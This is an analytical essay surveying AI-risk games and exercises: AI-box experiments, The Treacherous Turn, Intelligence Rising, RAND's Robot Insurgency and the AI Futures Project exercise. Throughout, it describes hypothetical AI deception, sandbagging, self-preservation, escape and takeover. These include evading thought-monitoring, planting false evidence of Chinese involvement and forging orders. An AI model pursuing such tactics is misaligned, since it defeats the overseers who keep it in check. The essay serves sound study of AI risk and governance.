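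The secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both consent. Yudkowsky's reason was that people who read a transcript would say the argument would not have worked on them and go on believing themselves immune. This concern is reasonable, since an AI player facing a different gatekeeper could have tried something different. But without a transcript, outsiders can't tell why a gatekeeper gave in. He may have come to believe that his character should release the AI, grown tired, or made a choice in a game that he would never have made in an AI laboratory.

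Slightly more is known about Tuxedage's win. Someone else read the log and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. When asked afterwards whether letting the AI out still seemed right, the gatekeeper, who plays as SoundLogic, thought for a while and said it did not. This suggests that the conversation really changed the gatekeeper's mind, but only temporarily, which would be a problem for anyone relying on a single guard. The cause of the change is still unknown.

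Hal Finney, a cryptographer, proposed a partial remedy that would keep the transcripts private. The gatekeeper would first answer questions in public, so that others could see how committed he was and offer him reasons not to give in, which would make a release more impressive. Readers would still learn whether the gatekeeper opened the box but not how the AI player had portrayed the AI, because only the transcript records that. Yudkowsky himself described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

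### Several players, one AI

The Treacherous Turn is much less secretive and gives the AI a goal beyond escape. Its name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the moment when an AI that behaved well while weak becomes strong enough to turn on its makers. The game began at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try safety research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, mentored the team.

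The Treacherous Turn is a tabletop role-playing game, like Dungeons & Dragons, in which all the players together act as one misaligned AI in the modern world (Kokotajlo, 2023, *The Treacherous Turn is finished!*). A game master acts as storyteller and umpire, and controls the people who oppose the AI. Kokotajlo hoped that players would learn to look for weaknesses in AI safety plans by thinking from the AI's side.

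The scenario sets the AI's goal. In *A Game Called Reality*, the starter scenario, the AI has to maximise a score that measures expressions of human happiness. Game masters can also write their own scenarios, combining the route to advanced AI, the safety methods and the regulations that they consider most likely. Kokotajlo joked that game masters would soon be able to name the newest AI system, tell the players that it was secretly misaligned and ask what they would do. That opening doesn't specify a goal, so the players would have to supply one. Many would probably choose survival or world domination, because AIs in films have those goals.

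The AI's knowledge is divided into specialised areas that the designers call theories. According to The Treacherous Turn's *Web Tool*, a description of the game's companion software, each player typically controls one specialisation and tracks its upgrades and insights. The players have to talk to combine what they know. This gives the AI a kind of inner conversation, which is convenient for the players but may not resemble anything in a real system. Four people with time to discuss a plan will also notice more than one person would.

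Players spend compute points, which represent the AI's computing power, on computational actions. They can't have the AI think about everything at once, because spending points on studying the people around it, for example, leaves fewer for other work. The software records the points, whether each action is complete and how much time has passed in the game, mostly for a slower version of play called long mode.

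Superior judgement is harder to represent. *Two AI risk related game design ideas*, the proposal that preceded the game, suggests giving the players a token each time the AI improves itself, which they can spend to undo what they have just done. If they have the AI send a message and the game master announces that an engineer has become suspicious, they can spend a token to undo it. In the story, the AI foresaw the engineer's reaction and never sent the message. The proposal also lets players pause the game and talk for as long as they like, to represent a mind that runs faster than a human one.

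The tokens let ordinary people play a character with better foresight than their own, without the game master having to declare that the AI has been clever. But the players can foresee only the game master's rulings. If the game master has a poor idea of how engineers behave, 20 tokens will help the players predict those rulings, not what real engineers would do. The players also still have to think of every plan themselves, because the tokens only let them undo bad ones.

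In the same proposal, the AI risks discovery because human overseers can read its thoughts. The game master keeps a growing list of forbidden words, and an alarm goes off if any player says one aloud, even while planning. This is a crude model of surveillance, but it puts the players under some of the pressure that the AI would face, whereas most role-playing games let players plot safely.

### A turn in the nursing home

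*AI takeover tabletop RPG*, a call for playtesters before the game's release, sets the starter scenario in a nursing home. The AI is a game-playing system deployed there that treats the real world as a new game. It has noticed that this game continues outside the building but can't get there, so it tries to find the internet.

The Treacherous Turn's *Downloads* page (2023) lists the AI's starting theories as physical, agentic and epistemic. Roughly, these cover the material world, the behaviour of people and other agents, and ways of finding things out. The AI has no digital theory, although many of its obstacles are digital. It begins at a stage called Confinement.

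In one possible turn with three players, the game master says that a resident who seldom smiles has just beamed at her grandson's face on a carer's phone, and that the score has risen. The player with epistemic theory wants to know where the grandson is, since he isn't in the building. The player with agentic theory expects the carer to repeat anything that cheers the residents up. The player with physical theory can describe the phone as an object. All three know what a video call is, but their character doesn't, so they have to pretend not to.

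They spend most of their compute points on studying how residents react to relatives, then ask the carer whether families could join the afternoon games by phone. One of them enters the plan in the event log. The game master rolls dice and rules that the carer likes the idea but has to ask her manager, who allows half an hour a week under supervision. The players mark the plan as finished, the game master advances the clock, and the AI has its first brief contact with the outside world.

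This turn would alarm no one, since the residents talk to their families and a kind volunteer might have made the same request. The AI's goal becomes distinctive only when the players realise that the score counts expressions of happiness, so a smile put on for a photograph may be worth as much as a real one. Players who have grown fond of the residents may keep trying to make them happy, but then they are playing a well-meaning person with an odd way of talking. Others may choose something grotesque to make the group laugh. It is harder to pursue the score steadily, without affection for the residents or pleasure in being the villain.

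### Fun and realism

The designers knew they were making entertainment. In the comments on *The Treacherous Turn is finished!*, a reader passed on a friend's complaint that the announcement put usefulness for AI safety ahead of fun. One of the people behind the game replied that it was "approximately 100% optimized to be fun". He said that nobody would learn from a game they did not want to play, and that he thought the realism added to the fun.

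Realism should make the game more fun up to a point, because it is more satisfying to outwit a manager who behaves like a manager than one who believes anything. But realism and fun can conflict. A misaligned AI's best strategy might be to obey for several years, and few groups of friends would spend four evenings playing that. The designers describe the starter scenario as lighthearted and say that it rewards players who take risks and attempt outlandish plans. Progress is easy, and players learn from setbacks rather than being punished for them. These choices suit beginners, but an AI with only one chance to avoid discovery would have reason to be far more cautious.

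Readers of the original proposal had anticipated some of this. One warned that role-playing games often follow a human-like narrative and what is fun rather than what is likely, especially when nobody knows what an advanced AI would do. Another thought it would be hard to simulate an opponent smarter than the players, and that a successful simulation wouldn't be fun because the players would lose. Someone else replied that players enjoy a game more if they can lose it.

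In The Treacherous Turn, the players control the AI, so the game master is the one tempted to favor it. If a sensible technician unplugged the AI in the first hour, the game would be over. The game master therefore has good reason to make the technician a little slow, or to let the players talk their way out of trouble, as the hero of a story usually does. The AI's success in such a game is weak evidence about what would happen in a real nursing home, let alone an AI company.

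The game could still show how its players expect events to unfold, and the proposal suggested watching AI researchers and policy specialists play for this reason. The testers' games might have provided material for this, because the designers said they might pay for audio recordings of complete sessions. A recording would let someone check whether the players kept to the AI's goal or drifted towards their own. Nobody can check this for the AI-box games because of their secrecy. Kokotajlo thanks many testers in the announcement but doesn't report how their games went.

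Attendees at ControlConf, a 2026 conference on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control, played a lighter game in which they acted as deceptive AI agents who also tried to catch one another. Transformer's *What I learned roleplaying as a rogue AI* is a journalist's account of taking part.

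## Intelligence Rising: people play the labs and an umpire decides whether the AI is safe

Unlike in The Treacherous Turn, players in Intelligence Rising run the governments and companies that might build a dangerous AI. Nobody plays the AI, even after a team has built it.

### From free-form role-play to four teams

The game began in July 2017 with a three-person role-play at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. One of the three was Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. According to CSER's web page *Intelligence Rising*, this first session did not end well.

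Over the next two years, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran free-form games in which players could take almost any role, from head of state to campaigner, and attempt anything they had time for. They wanted the play to be realistic but not timid, so they suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player considered only 10% likely. In one game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By the end of that game, set in 2035, unemployment was 17.1% and China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. Someone had also developed an AI as capable as a human, and press sources put the chance that it was safe at between 25% and 75%.

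These games varied so much that the organisers struggled to find patterns in them. In September 2019, a workshop in Oxford produced a structured version with four teams: the US and Chinese governments, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and the Chinese technology firm Tencent. Some later games used Microsoft or Baidu instead. The designers had tried other roles, but players rarely affected the outcome unless they could build advanced AI or directly govern those who did. An online version followed in 2020, when the pandemic prevented people from meeting.

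### How a turn works

Each turn represents two years. According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a slide deck that introduces players to the rules, a turn takes about half an hour and a game lasts four to six turns.

The teams first negotiate, then each chooses two policy actions, at least one of them public, without knowing the others' choices. A policy action can be anything the players can describe, such as passing a law, blockading a port or hacking a rival. Each team has scores for hard power, soft power, cyber power and budget, which it draws on to carry out its actions.

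Each team also assigns its AI "talent", mainly researchers, to projects on a technology tree, a chart on which each advance opens up later ones. For example, a general language model gives its developer an extra point of talent and opens up a text-completion product, which adds to the budget, and automated propaganda, which adds to soft power. A team can keep its research secret from everyone except the facilitator.

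The facilitator then resolves all the actions together, rolling six-sided dice on which a 5 or 6 is a success, and describes how the world has changed. In the first structured version, each point of talent gave a project one die. Suppose Alphabet puts four points into a more capable model and one into safety research. If a single success completes a project, the model has about an 80% chance of completion (1 − (2/3)^4), and the safety research has a one in three chance. The players may care about safety, but any points they put into it can't go toward keeping up with Tencent.

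A team wins if it safely develops one of the most advanced systems, or if one of its four scores stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if any team develops such a system without sufficient safety measures.

### The safety roll

A team can end the game by deploying either artificial general intelligence, which the rules define as an agent that pursues goals, or "comprehensive AI services", a broad collection of AI systems that do separate jobs. When a team is ready to deploy either one, the facilitator almost always asks whether it would rather wait. If the team goes ahead, the facilitator considers how much safety research the players have done, decides how to settle whether the system is safe, and usually rolls dice. The result determines whether the closing story is about prosperity or catastrophe.

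Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators made this ruling in slightly different ways, even though they learned from one another's games. Those small differences could decide the ending. One facilitator might think the completed safety research gives the system an 80% chance of being safe. Another, who doubts that methods developed on weaker systems would work on a much stronger one, might say 40%. Two groups could then make identical choices for ten years, and the world would probably survive under the first facilitator but be destroyed under the second.

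Several teams often deploy on the final turn. Each then rolls separately, and a single failure is enough to cause a bad ending. If two systems each have an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that both are safe is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. With three systems it is about 51%. This reflects a real concern that more developers in an AI race create more opportunities for a disastrous mistake. But the games can't serve as independent evidence for that concern, because the added danger comes from their rules.

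### Forty-three games and three facilitators

A 2025 study in *Futures* by Gruetzemacher and colleagues covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Existing groups, including four AI companies, seven university courses and seven think tanks or non-profits, arranged the others. These games usually had 8 to 12 players. In at least ten of the 43, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so.

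The study is based on the recollections of Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, who facilitated the games. They were supposed to complete a form after each of the 43 games, but forms exist for only 17. They also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games. To refresh their memories, Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated, gave each facilitator a document based on the forms that facilitator had completed. Each then listed the behaviour he had seen repeatedly, and the three sorted their lists into themes together. When they write that something happened "in most games", they are therefore reporting a shared impression, which may give too much weight to spectacular betrayals because these are easier to remember than uneventful turns.

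The same three people helped design the game and write the study. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions, and that their views are not independent because they regularly exchanged lessons. Some of their findings also follow from the design. For example, they built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. Their observation that government players usually acted too late is therefore weak evidence about real governments.

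### How players ran the AI companies

Players often ran their companies as rogue labs, promoting safety in negotiations while assigning most of their researchers to making AI more capable. Once the most advanced systems were within reach, they hurried to fill the gaps in their safety research and tried to get governments to share the cost. Some of these players may have meant what they said about safety, since a company can believe that safety research is essential and still hope that someone else will pay for it.

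Secret actions made it easy to break promises. In an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing AI until all the safety research is complete, then carries on in secret. Players of US companies went behind their government's back much more often than players of Chinese ones. In most games, teams publicly condemned unethical behaviour while using underhand tactics themselves.

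In a few games, players agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator could then ask each party in secret whether it would comply or cheat, and cheating was harder if the parties had put effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research resources cheated. This suggests that promises are easily broken without inspection, but the question may have encouraged cheating, because some players might not have thought of it until they were asked.

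Theft was among the most common events. Governments and companies stole research secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model and let anyone who has them run it. Teams that had neglected security often learned near the end of the game that a rival had taken what they had developed. A thief might also have no time to adapt the original developer's safety research, so a careful company's work could end up being used carelessly. Sometimes the side that was behind attacked the leader to prevent deployment, and a few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

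No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator almost always offered the choice and many players knew the risks. In some games, players paused development before AI reached that level. This often led to better outcomes, although the facilitators thought such pauses might be less realistic.

The timing of the offer may explain part of the difference. By then the players had spent hours pursuing the technology, and the session was often nearly over. A team that waits on the last turn gives up its chance to win with the technology, whereas a real company that waits will still exist the next day. Payne found a similar effect in his simulated nuclear crises, where GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive when it had a deadline.

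Players may also have told themselves that a careful company should deploy before a reckless one does. Under the rules, this helps only if it stops the reckless company from deploying. If the reckless company's system has a 50% chance of being safe and the careful company's has an 80% chance, deploying both instead of only the reckless company's lowers the chance of a good ending from 50% to 40%, because both must be safe.

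### What the game shows and hides by leaving out the AI

Nobody plays the AI in Intelligence Rising, so all the scheming comes from people. The games suggest that rivalry and secrecy can lead to a disastrous deployment even when no AI manipulates anyone. The players also portray only humans, and Green and Armstrong's students predicted real decisions fairly well when playing human roles.

In Intelligence Rising, the AI cannot affect whether people consider it safe. An AI with its own player might behave well during safety tests and wait. It might convince a chief executive that a rival was about to deploy, or deliberately do poor work on the research meant to make its successor safe. If a foreign government tried to steal it, the AI might help the thieves because it expected more freedom with them. A misaligned AI in the game does none of this. Systems lower on the technology tree bring new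 abilities and problems such as unemployment, but have no plans of their own.

The safety roll also reduces misalignment to a single moment. Before the roll, the AI has no hidden goal for players to discover. They can do more safety research, but they can't catch the AI lying and then argue about whether to tell the government. After a bad roll, the facilitator narrates the catastrophe, and the players can't shut the system down or bargain with it. The game therefore represents the decision to deploy in much more detail than the behaviour that would make deployment dangerous.

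### Playing China and the American president

The players came mostly from Europe and the United States, and many were much more comfortable representing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. The facilitators could not tell whether the more confident portrayals were also more accurate. Even Americans had difficulty portraying US presidents. Every second turn, the facilitator rolled dice to decide a US election, and if the other party won, the same players had to represent the new president. They struggled to switch quickly, and their portrayals of Republican presidents varied widely.

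Players usually portrayed China as more predictable than the United States and at least as serious about AI safety. Although the facilitator had introduced China's government and its technology company as separate teams, their players often sat together and planned as one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they have become more accepting of the idea that China might win an AI race, especially under an agreement that protected Western countries' autonomy, mainly because this would be far better than a global catastrophe. But any impression from the games that China would be a safer winner came largely from Western players who were less at ease playing China. They may have simplified it into a country with a single will, much as ChatGPT portrayed a Russia that worked more smoothly than the real one.

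Avin and colleagues also noticed that many people in the early games had some idea of what a US president wants but not of what a technology chief executive or the head of an AI lab does. These players could easily fall back on the ruthless executive of films and novels. Later players knew more about AI risk and played their parts more confidently. Comparing the four games at AI companies with the rest could show whether people who work at such companies portray them as less reckless.

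### Newer versions

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on research into how governments could regulate the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games with this feature from their study. They found that government players struggled to think of inventive regulations, but this may not apply to the newer version, which gives those players more material to draw on.

The choice of companies has also changed. The designers had concentrated on technology giants, and they concede that small start-ups went on to develop many of the most innovative systems. By 2025, Axios reported, the company teams represented firms such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. The designers had also deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than they expected, so that players would take rapid change seriously, and this pace proved more accurate than their own forecasts.

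A charity called Technology Strategy Roleplay now manages the game. Its *Trustees' Report* (2024) describes training more facilitators, which should make the results less dependent on three people's beliefs. The charity could then also give several facilitators the same final position and compare the odds they assign to a safe AI. More than 250 people have taken part so far, according to a Google DeepMind text reposted by The Living Library. The charity has also worked with DeepMind on a game about AI in science, and SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) advertised a public demonstration of a simulation called Science 2030.

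Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe that playing Intelligence Rising can greatly change people's views about AI, but they base this on their impressions during and immediately after the games. They wrote in 2025 that a more rigorous evaluation using surveys and interviews was under way. CSER also describes surveys of participants before and after the game, and promises to publish the results.

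## RAND's Robot Insurgency: officials face a scripted rogue AI

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise starts after AI agents have escaped human control, and the players have to advise the US President on how to respond. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, the AI usually becomes dangerous in the last minutes of a session, and the facilitator narrates the disaster.

RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and published the results that October. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, in which the heads of departments and agencies agree on advice to the President. A facilitator chaired the meeting as National Security Advisor. Smith and colleagues call this light role-play, meaning that each player represented the interests of an office but did not have to imitate anyone who had held it.

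### Two briefings, one week apart

The scenario is set in late 2025 or early 2026. In the first turn, the committee learns of a massive cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power networks. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption nationwide, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. The intelligence agencies cannot tell who is responsible. An expert briefs the players and answers their questions, and the facilitator leads a discussion of what to recommend. Possible responses include military action against a suspected state and shutting down digital systems.

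In the second turn, set a week later, the committee receives confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate with anyone. The players discuss what to do now and reconsider their earlier advice. The two turns together take two hours.

Nobody plays the agents, and RAND wrote both briefings beforehand, so nothing the committee recommends in the first turn changes what the agents do in the second. If one group isolated every suspect data centre and another spent the hour planning to confront China, both would hear the same news in the second turn, set a week later. Because the players' decisions do not shape events, Robot Insurgency is not a wargame by the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, although RAND calls the series "games" as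 well as exercises.

### Who sat on the committee

RAND's table of participants shows that the four groups were very different.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
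| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Current and former officials, including former deputy secretaries, civil servants and military officers, filled 17 of the 50 places. Eleven of those places were in the last run, while the third run had only one official among its 12 players. The results therefore describe think-tank analysts at least as much as officials. Comparing the last two runs might have shown whether officials and analysts reacted differently, but Smith and colleagues combine the results of all four runs.

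RAND mainly looked for people whose offices dealt with AI or national security, or who had taken an interest in AI. A real Principals Committee might know less about AI than these players did. But some of the players had experience of the roles they were playing, which is a considerable advantage over Western players trying to represent the Chinese government.

### One attack, three incompatible responses

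The players' advice depended mostly on who they thought had carried out the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, the two countries would have to cooperate quickly to lock down networks before it spread further.

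A government can't easily do all of these. Mobilising forces against China would make it very hard to get its help with a rogue AI, and sharing information about vulnerable networks would be reckless if China had launched the attack. Players in every run therefore wanted a faster way to establish who was responsible. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever it was, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

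Uncertainty about further attacks made players more willing to act aggressively. They wanted to switch off the machines most at risk but did not know which those were, or whether the government could organise a shutdown. Private companies own most such systems, and foreign firms built some of them. The players used the Department of Homeland Security's existing list of critical sectors as a first guide to what to protect.

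In two runs, the players also discussed what to tell the public. Some thought citizens might have to destroy machines that could be turned against them. Others objected that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed to recover. They agreed only that the government would have to communicate well.

In every run, players wanted to attack the AI agents once they knew the agents were responsible, but nobody was sure how. They also wanted a prearranged private channel to China, because they thought it would take too long to set one up during the crisis. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the committee might not be able to trust its own messages.

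Three requests stood out. Players wanted to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, probably with help from AI companies. They wanted infrastructure that could survive the attack, including secure communications and backup systems. They also wanted a detailed plan, written before the crisis, for finding compromised machines and shutting them down. They emphasised preparing in advance because many of them thought current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread as far as this one.

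### How far the agents had already spread

That last judgement depends heavily on the scenario. RAND decided that the agents would be all over the world by the second briefing, and the players' pessimism was a sensible response. It is not evidence that a real AI could spread so widely in a week, or that nobody would stop it on the way. If such agents could run only in large data centres, for example, the committee would have had fairly few places to search.

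The players' pessimism fits a later analysis of the available weapons. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considered some of the most extreme measures the United States might take alone. Vermeer also co-wrote the report on Robot Insurgency, whose players suggested responses as drastic as electromagnetic pulse weapons. A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces such a pulse, which can damage electronics. Each explosion would have a strong effect over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150. Even then, buildings would shield many computers, the power grids that people depend on might fail, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike.

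Vermeer also considers shutting down the whole internet, but it has too many alternative routes for this to be easy. Another option is to release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one, but these might also get out of control. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide. But he too starts from the assumption that the AI has already spread that far, and he deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which might be most useful before an AI has gone very far.

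### How the script influences the advice

The script also partly explains why attribution mattered. Players would naturally want to know who had killed 26 people, and RAND withheld the answer for the whole first turn. It is more informative that players leaned towards different responses depending on the likely culprit, and that the government could not combine those responses. This conflict came from the players' own ideas about how to deal with China, terrorists and an AI, so RAND did not have to build it into the briefing.

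An earlier RAND exercise shows how strongly a script can influence players' recommendations. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes a fictional crisis in which Iran threatens Saudi Arabia while cyberattacks disrupt both Saudi Arabia and the United States. More than 170 people took part in successive versions in the first half of 1995. In the early versions, Iranian forces were moving into a major Saudi city and the attacks inside the United States were easier to link to Iran, and many groups were ready to recommend major military action.

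The designers then toned down Iran's open military moves and added a powerful American protest movement against intervention. Many groups found it much harder to recommend decisive action. The script may not explain the whole change, because the designers had also brought in more senior players by then. Still, the change is a good reason to think that officials' advice on a rogue AI could depend on the script. The 2025 committees might have come much closer to recommending war if the first briefing had included a few more clues pointing to China.

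Most of the 1995 groups were deeply frustrated that the intelligence agencies could tell them so little about who had caused train and aircraft crashes. The 2025 players had much the same complaint, although the culprit was an AI. Attribution is evidently a problem with cyberattacks in general, and officials could work on it without first settling how likely a rogue AI is.

RAND's method also encouraged the requests for new capabilities and plans. The exercise was meant to find out what players would want in a crisis, and the notetakers recorded needs that the discussion only implied as well as those that players stated. Almost any group facing a catastrophe would want better information and a plan. The requests are useful as a list of what to investigate, but they do not show which would help most. Smith and colleagues propose running the scenario again with some of them in place, such as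 better-protected infrastructure or a way to identify the attacker quickly.

### Why RAND keeps the exercise short

RAND designed the exercise so that busy people could take part without preparing, which makes it practical to repeat a scenario with many groups. Smith and colleagues consider this repetition especially valuable because the effects of advanced AI are uncertain. They expect much US AI policy to develop in response to crises rather than in advance, and they want officials to have thought about some of those crises before they happen.

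The format is more than 30 years old. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, used it to survey more than 200 participants from Washington's policy community on the spread of nuclear weapons. In the version that Molander and colleagues describe, players face a crisis, then its aftermath, and then return to the present to discuss how to prevent the crisis. Two of the Robot Insurgency groups also took this last step. They discussed building shutdown switches into networked machines and worried about the effects on security and civil rights.

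A script suits this kind of survey because it makes the groups' advice easier to compare. RAND adjusted the scenario and the suggested courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion, which made comparison a little harder.

The drawback is that the committee has no opponent. *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009), a blog post about RAND's format, notes that all the players respond as a single group, which makes the exercise easier to run but leaves out strategic interaction. The same blog quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who thought a game needed at least two separate groups of decision-makers, neither fully aware of the other's plans. Only then could they bluff, bargain with or misunderstand each other.

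An AI player could have exploited the problem that the committees identified. Since the players would respond differently to China and to a rogue AI, the agents would have had good reason to leave false evidence of Chinese involvement. The committee, which wanted rapid analysis, would then have had to decide how far to trust it. When players isolated a data centre, the agents might already have moved elsewhere, or they might have stayed quiet until the committee reconnected it. The agents might also have used the compromised telephone network to issue a forged order from the President.

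Players in the second turn wanted to understand the AI's motives and psychology so that they could communicate with it, but it stayed silent whatever they did. A person playing the AI could also have replied. They might have offered to restore the power in return for being left alone, and the committee would have had to decide whether to trust the offer. They could have made different offers to Washington and Beijing, which would have tested whether officials could hold a common position against an opponent trying to divide them. The offers would still have been one person's guess at what such an AI would say.

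An umpire could have filled some of these gaps without an AI player by ruling on whether a shutdown worked, how many people it harmed and how far the agents had spread by the following week. The players would then have faced the consequences of their decisions, even if the AI never adapted to them.

### Other scripted crises

Robot Insurgency is a scenario in RAND's Day After AGI series. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Rich Girven of RAND reported 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds. In many of the games, the danger comes from how people use AI rather than from an AI with its own aims.

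*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build such an AI within a year, and an American company then says it already has one. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or slow down China's, while those who worried most about AI safety were more willing to seek an understanding with China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic.

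*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in the same format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals misuse a fictional AI model. The government has funded the model, so in the first turn it has some influence over the developer. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model that anyone can download, and that influence no longer helps.

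Other organisations use scripts too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation held in Washington that April. It began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference and then a possible Chinese breakthrough. Participants represented US agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign powers, such as China, but the account mentions no player for the AI. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that no plan existed for any of these events. Unlike the RAND players who wanted a detailed plan, he doubted that anyone could write one that covered them all.

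## The AI Futures Project exercise: a player draws the AI's goals

The players in Robot Insurgency wanted to communicate with the AI, but it never answered. In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, a player speaks for the AI after rolling dice to determine its goals. In this exercise, Adler played an AI that put its own survival first.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo also mentored the team behind The Treacherous Turn. More than a dozen sessions of the exercise informed the writing of *AI 2027*, and later sessions start from a point in its story. If a later session ends much as *AI 2027* does, the result only weakly supports the forecast, because the players began with its assumptions.

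### Starting position and rules

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the team has run the exercise more than 30 times. It takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. Participants have included congressional staff, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Play begins in April 2027. A US company has just built an AI that writes software better than any human, and China has stolen the model's weights and can run its own version. The organisers chose this date because they consider it the last point in their scenario that comes close to a robust prediction. After that, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves.

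The most detailed list of roles comes from an interview with Adler in Goldman's *Why this former OpenAI researcher thinks it’s time to start gaming out* (2025). In Adler's session, players played the branches of the US government, the President and his Chief of Staff, China's government and AI companies, Taiwan, NATO, and the leading Western AI company and its rivals. Others played the companies' safety teams, outside safety groups, the press and public, and the AI systems.

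Each round lasts half an hour and covers a few months. Between rounds, AI abilities grow at the pace that *AI 2027* forecast, even if the players disagree with it. The same person therefore plays an AI that becomes more capable each round, including at training its own successors.

A facilitator from the AI Futures Project runs the session and sometimes rolls dice when it is unclear what would happen. The job is demanding because a dozen people are making plans at once. One participant, who had also played a shorter game with a similar format, wished that outcomes in both games had depended on how good a strategy was rather than on what the game master had time to decide.

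Outsiders know little about the detailed rules. In the comments on *AI 2027*, a reader who wanted to play in Munich asked for a link to the rules. A potential volunteer commenting on *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the organisers' appeal for a developer, complained that the website contained "precious little mechanical information". The most important missing detail is the table of goals the AI player draws from, with the odds of each.

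### Why dice decide what the AI wants

When the organisers wrote *AI 2027*, they had to give the AI one set of goals. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, co-author Eli Lifland says the team did not know what goals such an AI would have, so they listed hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. In this hypothesis, the AI comes to value things that help with almost any goal, such as power and survival, for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving it a probability of only perhaps 10% or 20%.

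The player draws the AI's goals from a range that includes aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. Because the exercise can be repeated, it can cover more than one hypothesis about an AI's goals. Draws have produced an AI that followed something close to true morality, one that sought power within ethical limits, and Adler's self-preserving AI.

Lifland mentions a related problem with written forecasts: a story made only of likely steps has too few surprises. Suppose that each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event. A writer who always chooses the likeliest development will leave it out every month, yet the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52%. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* should perhaps have included more such events. Dice correct for this because they produce unlikely results about as often as their probabilities imply.

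The draw also forces people to play an AI with goals they would not have picked. Someone who would have chosen world domination may have to portray a mostly decent AI.

Intelligence Rising also uses dice to decide whether an AI is safe, but only when a team deploys it. In the AI Futures Project exercise, the AI has its goals from the first round and can act on them throughout, though the other players may not know what those goals are. In one session, the Western AI was aligned, but whenever the Western players tried to test its abilities, its player announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The others assumed it was misaligned and were horrified. Afterwards, the AI player explained that the aim had been a smooth transition to a world with advanced AI.

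The mistake came from the players, so it is more informative than the draw. They had strong reason to watch for a treacherous AI, but they misread a friendly one because an AI that holds back for good reasons looks much like one that is hiding something.

How often the AI is misaligned across sessions reflects the organisers' beliefs, which set the odds in the table, and is not evidence about real systems. If the table makes two draws in three misaligned, the AI will be misaligned in about two-thirds of sessions.

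### A good ending from a lucky roll

The draw already clearly mattered in November 2024, when participants at The Curve conference played two games of an early version. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, played OpenAI in one of them and described it in *AI 92 Behind the Curve*. He acted as he thought its chief executive, Sam Altman, would. Altman then lost a power struggle over a combined US project because of a die roll, and Mowshowitz ended up playing Elon Musk.

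Mowshowitz's game ended well, which he attributed to the roll that had given the AIs good values at the start. In his judgement, the same play would otherwise have led to disaster. The players agreed on a pause near the end, but he thought it was too loose to work and that misaligned AIs would have prevented a stricter one.

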